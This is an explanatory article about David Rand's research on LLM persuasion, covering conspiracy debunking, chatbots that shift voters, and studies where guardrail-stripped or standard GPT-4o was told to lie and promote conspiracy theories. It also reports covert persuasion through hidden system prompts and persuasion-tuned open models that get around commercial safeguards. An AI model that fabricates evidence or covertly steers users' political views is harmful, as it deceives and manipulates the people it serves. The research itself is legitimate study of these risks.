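# David G. Rand's views on the risks and benefits of AI persuasion

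## 2024 to autumn 2025: a tool for correcting false beliefs, and an early warning

David G. Rand is a behavioural scientist at Cornell University who studies why people believe false claims, why they share them and what changes their minds. He was a professor at MIT until 2025. Since 2024 much of his work has involved large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as GPT or Claude that are trained on text and can hold a written conversation. He and his collaborators have an LLM argue with people about something they believe, and measure how much the belief changes. Rand concludes that persuasive AI can correct false beliefs with evidence, and that people can equally use it to mislead others or sway voters. Technology that can be used for good or harm in this way is usually called dual-use. Whether persuasive AI helps or harms depends partly on guardrails, the restrictions a developer builds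 into a model to stop harmful output.

Rand's earlier research was mostly about social media, and he summarized it in a public discussion in May 2024. Justin Hendrix, the moderator, published the discussion that August as *Using AI to Engage People about Conspiracy Beliefs*. When researchers ask people which headlines they would share, the answers depend heavily on political identity and little on whether the headlines are true. When asked how accurate the headlines are, people rate the true ones far higher, and political identity has relatively little influence. Rand argued that people mostly don't want to spread falsehoods, but a feed full of baby pictures and memes gives them no reason to think about accuracy. He admitted that he had once retweeted something because it was so good, and a couple of hours later a colleague asked him whether it was real. In *Shifting attention to accuracy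 can reduce misinformation online* (2021), he and his colleagues proposed reminding people to think about accuracy. In a later test they showed advertisements about accuracy to 33 million Facebook users and 75,000 Twitter users, who then shared less misinformation.

Rand already thought that facts mattered more than people assumed, but he made an exception for committed conspiracy theorists. When reporters asked him how to change such a person's mind, as they often did, he would answer that it was basically a lost cause and that prevention was a better use of effort. He recalled this in Masters of Scale's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?*, a podcast interview from around the time of his move to Cornell. He accepted the standard view in psychology that people hold such beliefs because the beliefs meet a need, such as one for certainty or control, and so dismiss any evidence that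 threatens them. When his colleague Thomas Costello came to him with several ideas for instructing an AI to do debunking (arguing, with evidence, that a conspiracy theory is false), Rand told him to pick one and not spend much time on it, because it would probably fail.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested a rival explanation, that debunking had failed because it was too generic. Believers often know more about their theory than the sceptics who argue with them, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence. Rand told MIT Sloan, his business school at the time, that the difficulty might lie in assembling the right facts. An LLM can draw on a great deal of information to answer the specific points a person raises.

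The experiments covered 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence they found convincing in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo, then the newest version of OpenAI's GPT-4, condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant gave that sentence a belief score from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50 from the analysis. The remaining participants exchanged three rounds of written messages with GPT-4 Turbo over about eight minutes. For the treatment group, the researchers gave the model each participant's theory, reasons and score, and instructed it to persuade the participant out of the belief. The control group talked with the same model about American healthcare, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. The researchers told everyone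 that they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, everyone scored the sentence again.

In the first experiment belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points. Rand usually quotes a fall of about 20%, which is relative to where people started, so someone at 80 would end up at about 64. Just over a quarter of the treated participants in the first experiment finished below 50, compared with 2.4% of the controls. Rand said on the podcast that three quarters of the treated participants still believed the theory after the conversation.

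He had expected any effect to fade. Costello and his co-authors contacted the participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return toward their original beliefs. The result held even when they assumed that the 14% who did not reply had fully returned to their original belief. Belief in other conspiracy theories, which the conversations had not covered, also fell, by about 3 points, and was still about 2.5 points lower after two months. The effect was weaker for people whose theory was more important to their worldview. Among those who gave it the highest importance rating, belief fell by only about 6 points.

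Rand's running example is a participant who was 100% sure that 9/11 was an inside job. The participant's evidence was that World Trade Center Building 7 collapsed although no plane had hit it, and that President Bush showed no surprise when an aide whispered the news to him in a classroom. The model's reply accepted both facts but explained them differently. Debris from one of the towers had struck Building 7 and set it on fire, and Bush was trying not to cause a panic. The participant then cited reports of a controlled demolition and argued that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. The model's next reply attributed the supposed explosions to the sound of successive floors collapsing, and said that nobody could have spent months rigging the basement unnoticed. It agreed that jet fuel burns at about 1,000°C and steel melts at about 1,500°C, but added that steel has lost half its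 strength at 650°C. The participant's belief score fell from 100 to 40. Rand acknowledged on the podcast that this was a particularly good example, and the 60-point fall is several times the average.

To check whether the model had persuaded people with false claims, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker, who examined one representative conversation from each of the 11 main groups of conspiracy theories. Of the 128 claims GPT-4 Turbo made in these conversations, the fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading. The sample is small, and the result applies more to famous theories, on which the model had plenty of training data, than to obscure ones. About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really took place, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, but the estimate is very imprecise because there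 were so few of them.

### Facts, rapport or the AI label

Besides presenting facts, GPT-4 Turbo was polite, told people that their doubts were understandable, and had no visible political side. In May 2024, Rand thought it quite likely that people were less defensive because they were talking to an AI.

His later experiments went against that guess. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people talk with GPT-4o, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Neither the label nor a more human-sounding style made a significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, by about 5. In the "expert" group, 21% of people suspected an AI, but leaving them out did not change the result. A Dutch and German team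 without Rand reported a slightly different finding in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). They found that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI, which would mean that the label makes them less persuasive. Both results are evidence against the idea that chatbots persuade people because they are labeled as AI.

The most direct evidence that facts cause the effect comes from *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025), which tested eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4 on 1,297 participants. The effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade without presenting any counterevidence. It persisted when the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate it, when the model was brief, and when it offered information without otherwise trying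 to persuade.

Two further comparisons support the same conclusion. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had marred the 2020 election. A conversation that appealed to participants' values worked no better than one that only addressed their claims. Rand also told The Wall Street Journal about then-unpublished experiments on the chatbot's tone. Affirming and neutral chatbots did equally well, and a condescending one did somewhat worse. When participants thought they were talking to an expert, condescension did not weaken the effect, though it made people less keen to talk. Tone may therefore matter more for getting a conversation started than for changing beliefs.

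In the same interview, Rand described a case from *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a study by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues. A participant claimed that Jews control the media. The model listed large media companies without Jewish owners, and when the participant then pointed to Facebook and Instagram, it described the role of Meta's institutional investors and board. The participant's belief score dropped from 89 to 20.

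### Conspiracy theories about recent events

If the method works by presenting facts, it should be less effective when few facts are available. Decades of investigation help answer a 9/11 theory, but there may be almost no evidence yet against a theory about last week's shooting. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), including Rand, report trying the method after two recent events. The first study began three days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with 472 believers. The second took place about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and used Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,042 believers. Both events were too recent to be in the models' training data, so the researchers wrote the available facts into the instructions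 and marked which claims journalists or officials had already refuted and which questions were still open.

In both experiments, belief fell by about 7 points more than in a control conversation. It also fell by about 6 points more than among people who read a list of 15 checked facts, so the conversation had an effect beyond the information itself. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence than it had with older theories. It spent more of the conversation urging caution, asking questions and pointing people to credible sources. After Kirk's death more was known, and the conversations were much like those about older theories. In 34 of them the model wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered, although excluding these barely changed the immediate results.

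On the podcast, when only the Trump experiment was done, Rand said that the model had worked just about as well as on the classic theories. That looks generous given the published effect of 7 points, against 12 to 17 in the *Science* experiments, even though the comparison is not quite fair. The *Science* analysis kept only people who scored 50 or more, while this one also included people whose answers were only possibly conspiratorial and whose scores had less room to fall.

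The same caution applies to the carry-over that Rand mentioned on the podcast. Two months after the first Trump experiment, a second gunman was caught near Trump, and people who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But in the Kirk experiment, the treated group was no less conspiratorial than the rest when asked about a shooting at a church in Michigan a few weeks later. Their belief in general conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for who had come back to answer. Costello and colleagues call the evidence for carry-over suggestive.

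### Rand's first position

In the May 2024 discussion, Hendrix asked whether responsible researchers were already far behind the people who use LLMs to manipulate others. Rand answered that the bad guys were already using the technology for bad things and would do so as much as they could, so he and his colleagues were looking for good uses that might serve as a response or antidote. This is a reasonable defence as long as the research does not teach manipulators much, a risk Rand did not discuss.

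Rand also hoped that "it will actually be easier to convince people of things that are true" than to mislead them. He called this an empirical question, and said there was some reason to think it might be so. The *Science* paper, which he wrote with Costello and Pennycook, is less hopeful. It warns that without guardrails such models might equally talk people into false beliefs, and describes the balance between true and false persuasion as a key open question. Lies may make for more compelling arguments, it says, in which case a model with looser guardrails could out-argue a more restricted one. When the paper came out, one expert who commented for the Science Media Centre in New Zealand called the result a double-edged sword, and asked what would happen if someone flipped the switch. The follow-up experiments do not settle whether truth has an advantage, because they show that people respond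 to what looks like relevant evidence, and a model can invent evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) later tested the question in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, and found no consistent advantage for truth.

When Hendrix asked whether a world of persuasive machines was exciting or scary, Rand said "definitely scary". Deepfakes and floods of fake content worried him much less than conversation did. He described an LLM posing as a lonely stranger who sends someone a direct message asking to chat. After two weeks of friendly conversation, it asks for money or mentions how good a certain presidential candidate is. Human scammers already do this, Rand said, but an LLM could do it on a far larger scale. His own experiments offer little evidence about that danger either way. They last a few minutes, nobody forms a relationship with the model,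 and they work through arguments that a sceptical reader could check, whereas the scam would work through trust.

### The case for benefits, and whether believers will talk to a chatbot

Rand kept arguing for good uses through 2025, in interviews and in an October article in *MIT Technology Review*. He saw many applications in healthcare, both to counter vaccine misinformation and to help people make informed decisions more generally. He also saw a use in local politics, because even people who follow national news closely tend to know very little about candidates for the school board or city council. A model could process all the candidates' statements and summarize where each one stands on the issues a voter cares about.

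He also tested how widely the method would work. In one experiment, the model explained to Republicans how structural factors, such as the legacy of slavery, contribute to the wealth gap between white and black Americans. Rand expected it to fail because the subject is so closely tied to political identity, but agreement rose by 15 to 20 percentage points among those who had initially rejected such explanations. He took this as more evidence that people have not heard the other side's case. The experiment also differed considerably from debunking, because people disagree politically about how much of the wealth gap is due to structural causes. A tool that can change people's views on that question is close to a tool for political persuasion in general.

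He was more guarded about ordinary chatbots. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that commercial LLMs mostly gave pretty good information but are also meant to give answers people like, so it is unclear how often they will correct users rather than flatter them. Someone could also instruct a model not to be accurate or neutral.

The most practical objection is that a person has to agree to the conversation. The *Science* paper concedes that few entrenched believers are likely to choose to talk to a chatbot, as Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) noted. Rand and his co-authors suggested reaching people in places they already use, such as when they type a conspiracy theory into a search engine. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told Axios that the bots would become material for new conspiracy theories. Rand agreed in 2024 that hardcore believers were the biggest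 unknown. The people in his experiments, however firm their views, had all accepted payment to take a survey. He thought the method would still be useful for the many "dabblers" who had only begun to explore conspiracy theories.

By 2025 Rand had evidence against the objection that nobody would talk to the chatbot without being paid. DebunkBot, a free website where anyone can go through the same procedure, had drawn more than 100,000 visitors with essentially no promotion, and Rand reported that their beliefs changed at least as much as those of the paid participants. It is unclear, though, whether these visitors included committed believers. Rand recommends using the site to rehearse an argument before Thanksgiving by typing in what a relative believes, and a visitor who does that has no belief of their own to give up. The podcast's host, Rana el Kaliouby, had tried it with COVID theories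 and felt that she would need to be a believer for it to really work. Rand also mentioned no control group or later follow-up for these visitors.

As part of his response, he and his colleagues have built versions of the tool for the social network Bluesky, so they don't have to wait for believers to visit. When someone tags one under a post, it replies with an assessment of the post's accuracy. The person who wrote the post sees the reply, and other people reading the comments may see it too, without having to agree to anything. But the experiments tested several rounds of private conversation, so their results may not apply to a single public reply.

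Wardle and co-authors (2026) raise a different objection, that the trials rely on short-term attitude change. The two-month follow-up answers the "short-term" part fairly well for the classic theories, since an eight-minute conversation still had nearly its full effect. The objection to relying on attitudes still holds, because almost all the data are ratings that people gave on a questionnaire, and none of the experiments tracked what people actually did. The second *Science* experiment did ask about intentions. People who had been through the debunking were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted the theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join a protest in support of the theory did not change significantly, but it had been low from the start.

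## December 2025: chatbots that move voters

If debunking works because the model supplies facts, then supplying facts might also change minds on questions where neither side is simply wrong. On 4 December 2025, Rand and two groups of co-authors published experiments in which LLMs argued for presidential candidates and government policies. In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, he said that the public worries a lot about AI interfering in elections, while political scientists tend to think people's opinions are very hard to change. He and his colleagues wanted to see how large the risk was.

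### Three elections

The first paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* with Rand and Pennycook as senior authors. In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then spent about six minutes exchanging messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful, keep to facts and fit its arguments to the participant's political preferences. They also gave it a second goal of getting its candidate's supporters to vote and discouraging the other candidate's supporters from voting. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

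*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Cornell's account of the research (Waldron, 2026), gives the main results for chatbots that focused on policy. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump, or about one and a half times the effect of an advertisement by the same comparison.

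The effects were much larger in the two 2025 elections the team studied next. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved the attitudes and voting intentions of opposed voters by about 10 points, which Rand called "a shockingly large effect to me". In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary for *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) pointed out that a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit shift. The effects were therefore smallest in the earlier contest, on which people probably had the firmest opinions.

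About a third of the effect remained a month later. Chatbots did much less to strengthen the views of people who already agreed with them. The political scientist Lisa Argyle, who was not involved in either paper, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not how they view their own. The chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. The Canadian and Polish results are more worrying because voting intentions changed there too, although people reported those intentions just after a persuasive conversation and may not vote accordingly.

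The researchers looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations, and supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success. When they prevented the model from using facts, it became far less persuasive, much as GPT-4 had in the debunking experiments. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stay factual. The researchers checked the claims with an AI model, which they validated against professional fact-checkers, and confirmed the difference with politically balanced groups of laypeople. Pennycook noted that the difference mirrors a pattern researchers often see on social media, where right-leaning users tend to post less accurate material than left-leaning ones do.

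### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The second paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science*. Rand was again a senior author, this time with Christopher Summerfield of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. Each of 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. They rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The newest models were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3, all well behind the models of late 2026.

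A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message that the same model wrote, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers then compared several factors that might make a model more persuasive.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points although they were thought to be the same size. OpenAI's later training had apparently added more persuasiveness than a hundredfold increase in computing power would have.

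Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization, a common fear about political AI, mattered little. Giving the model a person's initial attitude and reasons, or training it on such data together with age, gender and party, added 0.4 points on average to an effect of 8.5. This is compatible with the idea that debunking works by answering each believer's own evidence, because a model in conversation can respond to whatever the person writes without a profile prepared in advance.

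Instructions mattered more. A model moved people by 8.3 points when the researchers told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 points when they told it to focus on facts and evidence. Some techniques that persuasion researchers had developed for humans did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which involves drawing out the other person's experiences and listening without judgement.

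The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. In the method that worked, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This made Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, 2.3 points more persuasive. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people with little computing power could use such models to get around the safeguards on large commercial ones.

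The successful methods all led the model to make more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions the researchers tested.

### Why the most persuasive chatbots were less accurate

The fact-checking covered 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. The share fell with most of the changes that made models more persuasive.

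| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts | +2.3 points (all models) | 78% to 62% (GPT-4o, March 2025) |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o | +3.5 points | down 12.5 percentage points |
| Choosing the reply most likely to persuade (Llama) | +2.3 points | down 2.2 percentage points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama) | no significant change | up 4.9 percentage points |

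Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with all the most effective features would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. People would therefore hear roughly 15 accurate claims instead of 5, but also about 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1.

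Rand's explanation is that a chatbot that needs a million facts will eventually run out of good ones and fill its quota with worse ones. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he told Science News. In one experiment that supports this, the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, and it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also didn't make the chatbots more persuasive once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims.

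Rand suspects that models fabricate because they run out of accurate information, but the experiments did not test this directly. If he is right, a model with more accurate information should be able to make more claims before its accuracy suffers. Later experiments by several of the same researchers, without Rand, fit that expectation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. The trade-off may therefore be partly a weakness of particular models.

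In the same experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Rand also warned, in Waldron's account, that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A more knowledgeable model would not solve that problem, and fact-checkers who rate claims one at a time could approve every sentence of an argument that omits the other side entirely.

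### From a paid survey to an election

Rand told Scientific American that the findings contradict the prevailing view that changing people's minds about politics is extremely hard. He expects chatbots to become increasingly important in political campaigning. But according to Waldron, he also said that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it, and he considers that engagement hard to get. Adam Berinsky, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, called this the "delivery problem" in a comment reproduced in MIT Political Science's *Adam Berinsky quoted in editorial by Thomas B. Edsall*, and said that nobody had solved it. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise doubted that many people outside a survey would keep up a demanding political discussion with an AI.

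There is little doubt that AI is persuasive once a conversation starts. In the 2026 comparison with humans, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations about British policy issues and charitable giving. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On policy, the AI moved people 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. When the canvassers and the AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

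The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half per message. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore need to reach people fairly close to election day, or more than once.

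Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that the models are good persuaders. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he argues that persuasiveness is the easy part and getting someone's attention is hard. The preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will go on consuming relatively little political news however widely they use AI. Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the US midterms, are consistent with this. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and people asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

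### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports the most direct test of the delivery problem so far. The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and other familiar features, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user writes anything. The new prompt told the assistant to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant for the next eight weeks,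 and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on participants' five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 0.49 points. If the question had been a ballot measure, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The estimate for hidden persuasion was 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

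This is partly because the subject rarely came up. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it connects to everyday talk about jobs and money, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the treated group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had encountered it, and the assistant had raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

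The rarity of the assigned argument only partly explains the small effect. Among people who received it, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose habits gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. The passages that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A passing remark evidently persuades much less than a sustained argument. Treated participants were also slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

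The effect could be smaller or larger under other conditions. Velez and colleagues expect an even smaller effect on a polarized issue, and their payments probably created more openings than ordinary use would. But they deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not train the models to persuade, though Rand and his co-authors had found such training effective. The researchers add that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

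### What this does to Rand's warning

Velez and colleagues thank Rand, among others, for comments on their paper, but that does not show whether he agrees with it. Their results support his finding that a persuasive conversation can change political attitudes considerably, since they reproduced a large effect as a different team using newer models. The results also support his caveat about engagement, and suggest that engagement is very hard to get when people are using an assistant for something else. But they weaken any inference from the 10-point shifts in Canada and Poland to what chatbots would do to an electorate.

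They also bear on Rand's 2024 worry about a friendly stranger who chats with someone for two weeks and then mentions a candidate. Participants had a month to get used to the assistant before it started dropping hints, which had little effect. The comparison is loose, because people may trust an online friend more than a research project's chatbot, and someone posing as a friend could eventually move from hints to long arguments.

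The experiment did not test what happens when a campaign starts the conversation. American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and in the year of the midterms Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues noted reports that campaigns were using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. A campaign that texts a voter can bring up its candidate in the first line instead of waiting for a natural opening. The voter still has to reply and then keep reading for something like 14 minutes, the length of a typical policy conversation in the comparison with human experts. None of these experiments measured how many voters would do that without being paid.

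Zhongren Chen and colleagues, whom Simon cites, do try to include the cost of reaching people. They estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A saving of a quarter to a half would be reason enough for campaigns to adopt chatbots, as Rand expects them to, even if chatbots change far fewer votes than the survey experiments suggest.

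## 2026: testing whether truth has an advantage

Conspiracy theories are a better test of whether truth itself persuades than arguments about candidates and policies, in which neither side is simply true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, January 2026) reported three experiments on whether an LLM can talk people into a conspiracy theory as easily as out of one. Rand and Pennycook are among its eight authors. The July version, retitled *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, added a fourth experiment, bringing the total to 3,996 American participants. In the paper, "bunking" means arguing that a conspiracy theory is true, the reverse of debunking.

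The truth advantage hypothesis is that AI persuades people of true claims more easily than of false ones. There are good reasons to expect such an advantage. People are less gullible than is often assumed, and strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones do. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. If LLMs persuade by supplying facts, as Rand's earlier experiments suggest, they should be more persuasive when more facts support their side.

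But an argument can be compelling without real evidence behind it. A model that is allowed to lie can invent whatever sounds best instead of being limited to what actually happened, so falsehood might even have the advantage. Or the same techniques might work about equally well for promoting truth and falsehood.

### People who could go either way

To compare how well a chatbot can argue for and against conspiracy theories, the researchers asked people to describe a theory they were unsure about and give their reasons for and against it. An LLM checked that the answers sounded uncertain, and the analysis included only people whose belief score was between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). The believers recruited for the 2024 debunking experiments would not have suited this comparison,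 because someone who scores a theory at 90 can rise by only 10 points but can fall by 90. Comparing believers who hear a debunking with sceptics who hear a bunking would not have worked either, because the two groups differ psychologically in many other ways.

Participants could send up to ten messages and could stop after two. They knew they were talking to an AI. The model had instructions to be as persuasive as possible and explicit permission to lie and make up evidence. Everyone then rated the theory again. Those who had talked with the bunking chatbot then learned that it might have misled them, and had a second conversation that corrected its false claims.

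Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims with little evidence, but acknowledge that some conspiracy theories are true. A few participants may have picked a true one. This is unlikely to have affected the averages much, because the topics were ones like 9/11, chemtrails and the Kennedy assassination.

### Studies 1 and 2: up as easily as down

Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o from which FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had removed nearly all the guardrails. Bunking raised belief by 13.7 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1. One participant began at 49 on the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. During the conversation, the participant heard about supposedly classified documents and independent laboratories that had found barium and aluminium in the air. The participant ended at 99 and wrote that everyone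 needed to stand up and help bring about change. This shift was about as extreme as that of the 9/11 believer whom Rand likes to cite, but in the opposite direction.

Study 2 repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offered to developers. The researchers expected its guardrails to limit bunking, but it argued for conspiracy theories just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points after bunking and fell by 12.9 after debunking. Bunking had the larger effect in the first study and debunking in the second, but the difference was not statistically significant in either. With about 1,900 participants in all, the two studies are precise enough to rule out a large truth advantage in average belief, but not an advantage of a point or two.

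The results varied by topic. In Study 1, debunking moved people more than bunking did on 9/11 (26 points versus 19), the two were about equal on the Kennedy assassination, and bunking did better on COVID-19 and election manipulation. But the 9/11 group had only 43 people and the election group 56, too few to conclude that truth does best where investigators have had decades to collect evidence.

The accuracy scores are evidence against both of the stronger predictions. An AI fact-checker scored each claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). The debunking chatbot averaged 79 and the bunking chatbot 70 in Study 1, and the averages were 89 and 77 in Study 2. The bunking chatbots' lower accuracy did not make them noticeably less persuasive. More freedom to invent did not help much either, since the model without guardrails was less accurate than the standard one but not significantly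 more effective at bunking. This fits the earlier finding by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues that telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. People seem to respond to many specific, relevant claims, and they are poor at telling which are true.

The fourth experiment replaced GPT-4o with newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Even with its results included, Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for truth in how far beliefs moved.

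### Where debunking did better

Two chatbots can have the same average effect and still affect people differently. In Study 1, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while bunking moved 8% that far. Bunking was better at producing small changes, persuading many people that a theory might have some merit. Debunking persuaded fewer people but got them to abandon the theory more completely. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data. The scale may also explain part of it, because Study 1's debunking group started at about 55 on average and had slightly more room to fall than to rise.

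The second difference is that debunking changed what participants said they would post on social media far more than bunking did. This could matter more than a change of a few points in private belief, because conspiracy theories spread when people share them.

Because of these differences, Costello and colleagues think debunking could still win where both kinds of chatbot compete. If equal numbers of undecided people talked to each kind, average belief would stay about the same, but more people would firmly drop a theory than firmly adopt one. The whole group's later posts would lean toward the truth, so readers would see more scepticism than before. Bunked beliefs were also easy to correct, at least straight away.

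This argument is plausible, but the evidence on posting comes from mock posts that participants' friends never saw, so nobody risked looking foolish. Rand, Pennycook and a colleague gave some reason to take such answers seriously in 2020, when they reported that people's stated willingness to share political articles correlates with what is shared on Twitter. But a correlation across articles is weaker evidence than a record of what these participants posted in the following weeks would be.

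The argument also assumes that people would talk to both kinds of chatbot equally often, and the participants' ratings are a reason to doubt that.

### People preferred the chatbot that misled them

After the conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said how far they trusted AI in general. These are the averages from Study 1.

| Measure | Bunking | Debunking |
|---|---|---|
| Gave information the person had not heard before (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
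| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Adversarial (−2) to collaborative (+2) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Unbiased (−2) to biased (+2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Rise in trust in AI (on a scale from 1 to 7) | 0.51 | 0.37 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for bias, and the pattern was the same in Study 2, which used the standard model. People found the misleading chatbot more informative and less adversarial, but no more biased. They also trusted AI more after talking to the misleading chatbot than after talking to the accurate one.

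Costello and colleagues offer two explanations for these ratings. People had picked theories they found partly believable, so the debunking chatbot had to challenge their judgement while the bunking chatbot could confirm it. Claims that contradict the official account may also feel more informative because they are more surprising. The differences in ratings are modest, and they matter mainly because people outside an experiment choose which chatbots to talk to. The ratings suggest that people would slightly prefer to return to the misleading chatbot, which could offset some of the advantage that debunking has once a conversation starts.

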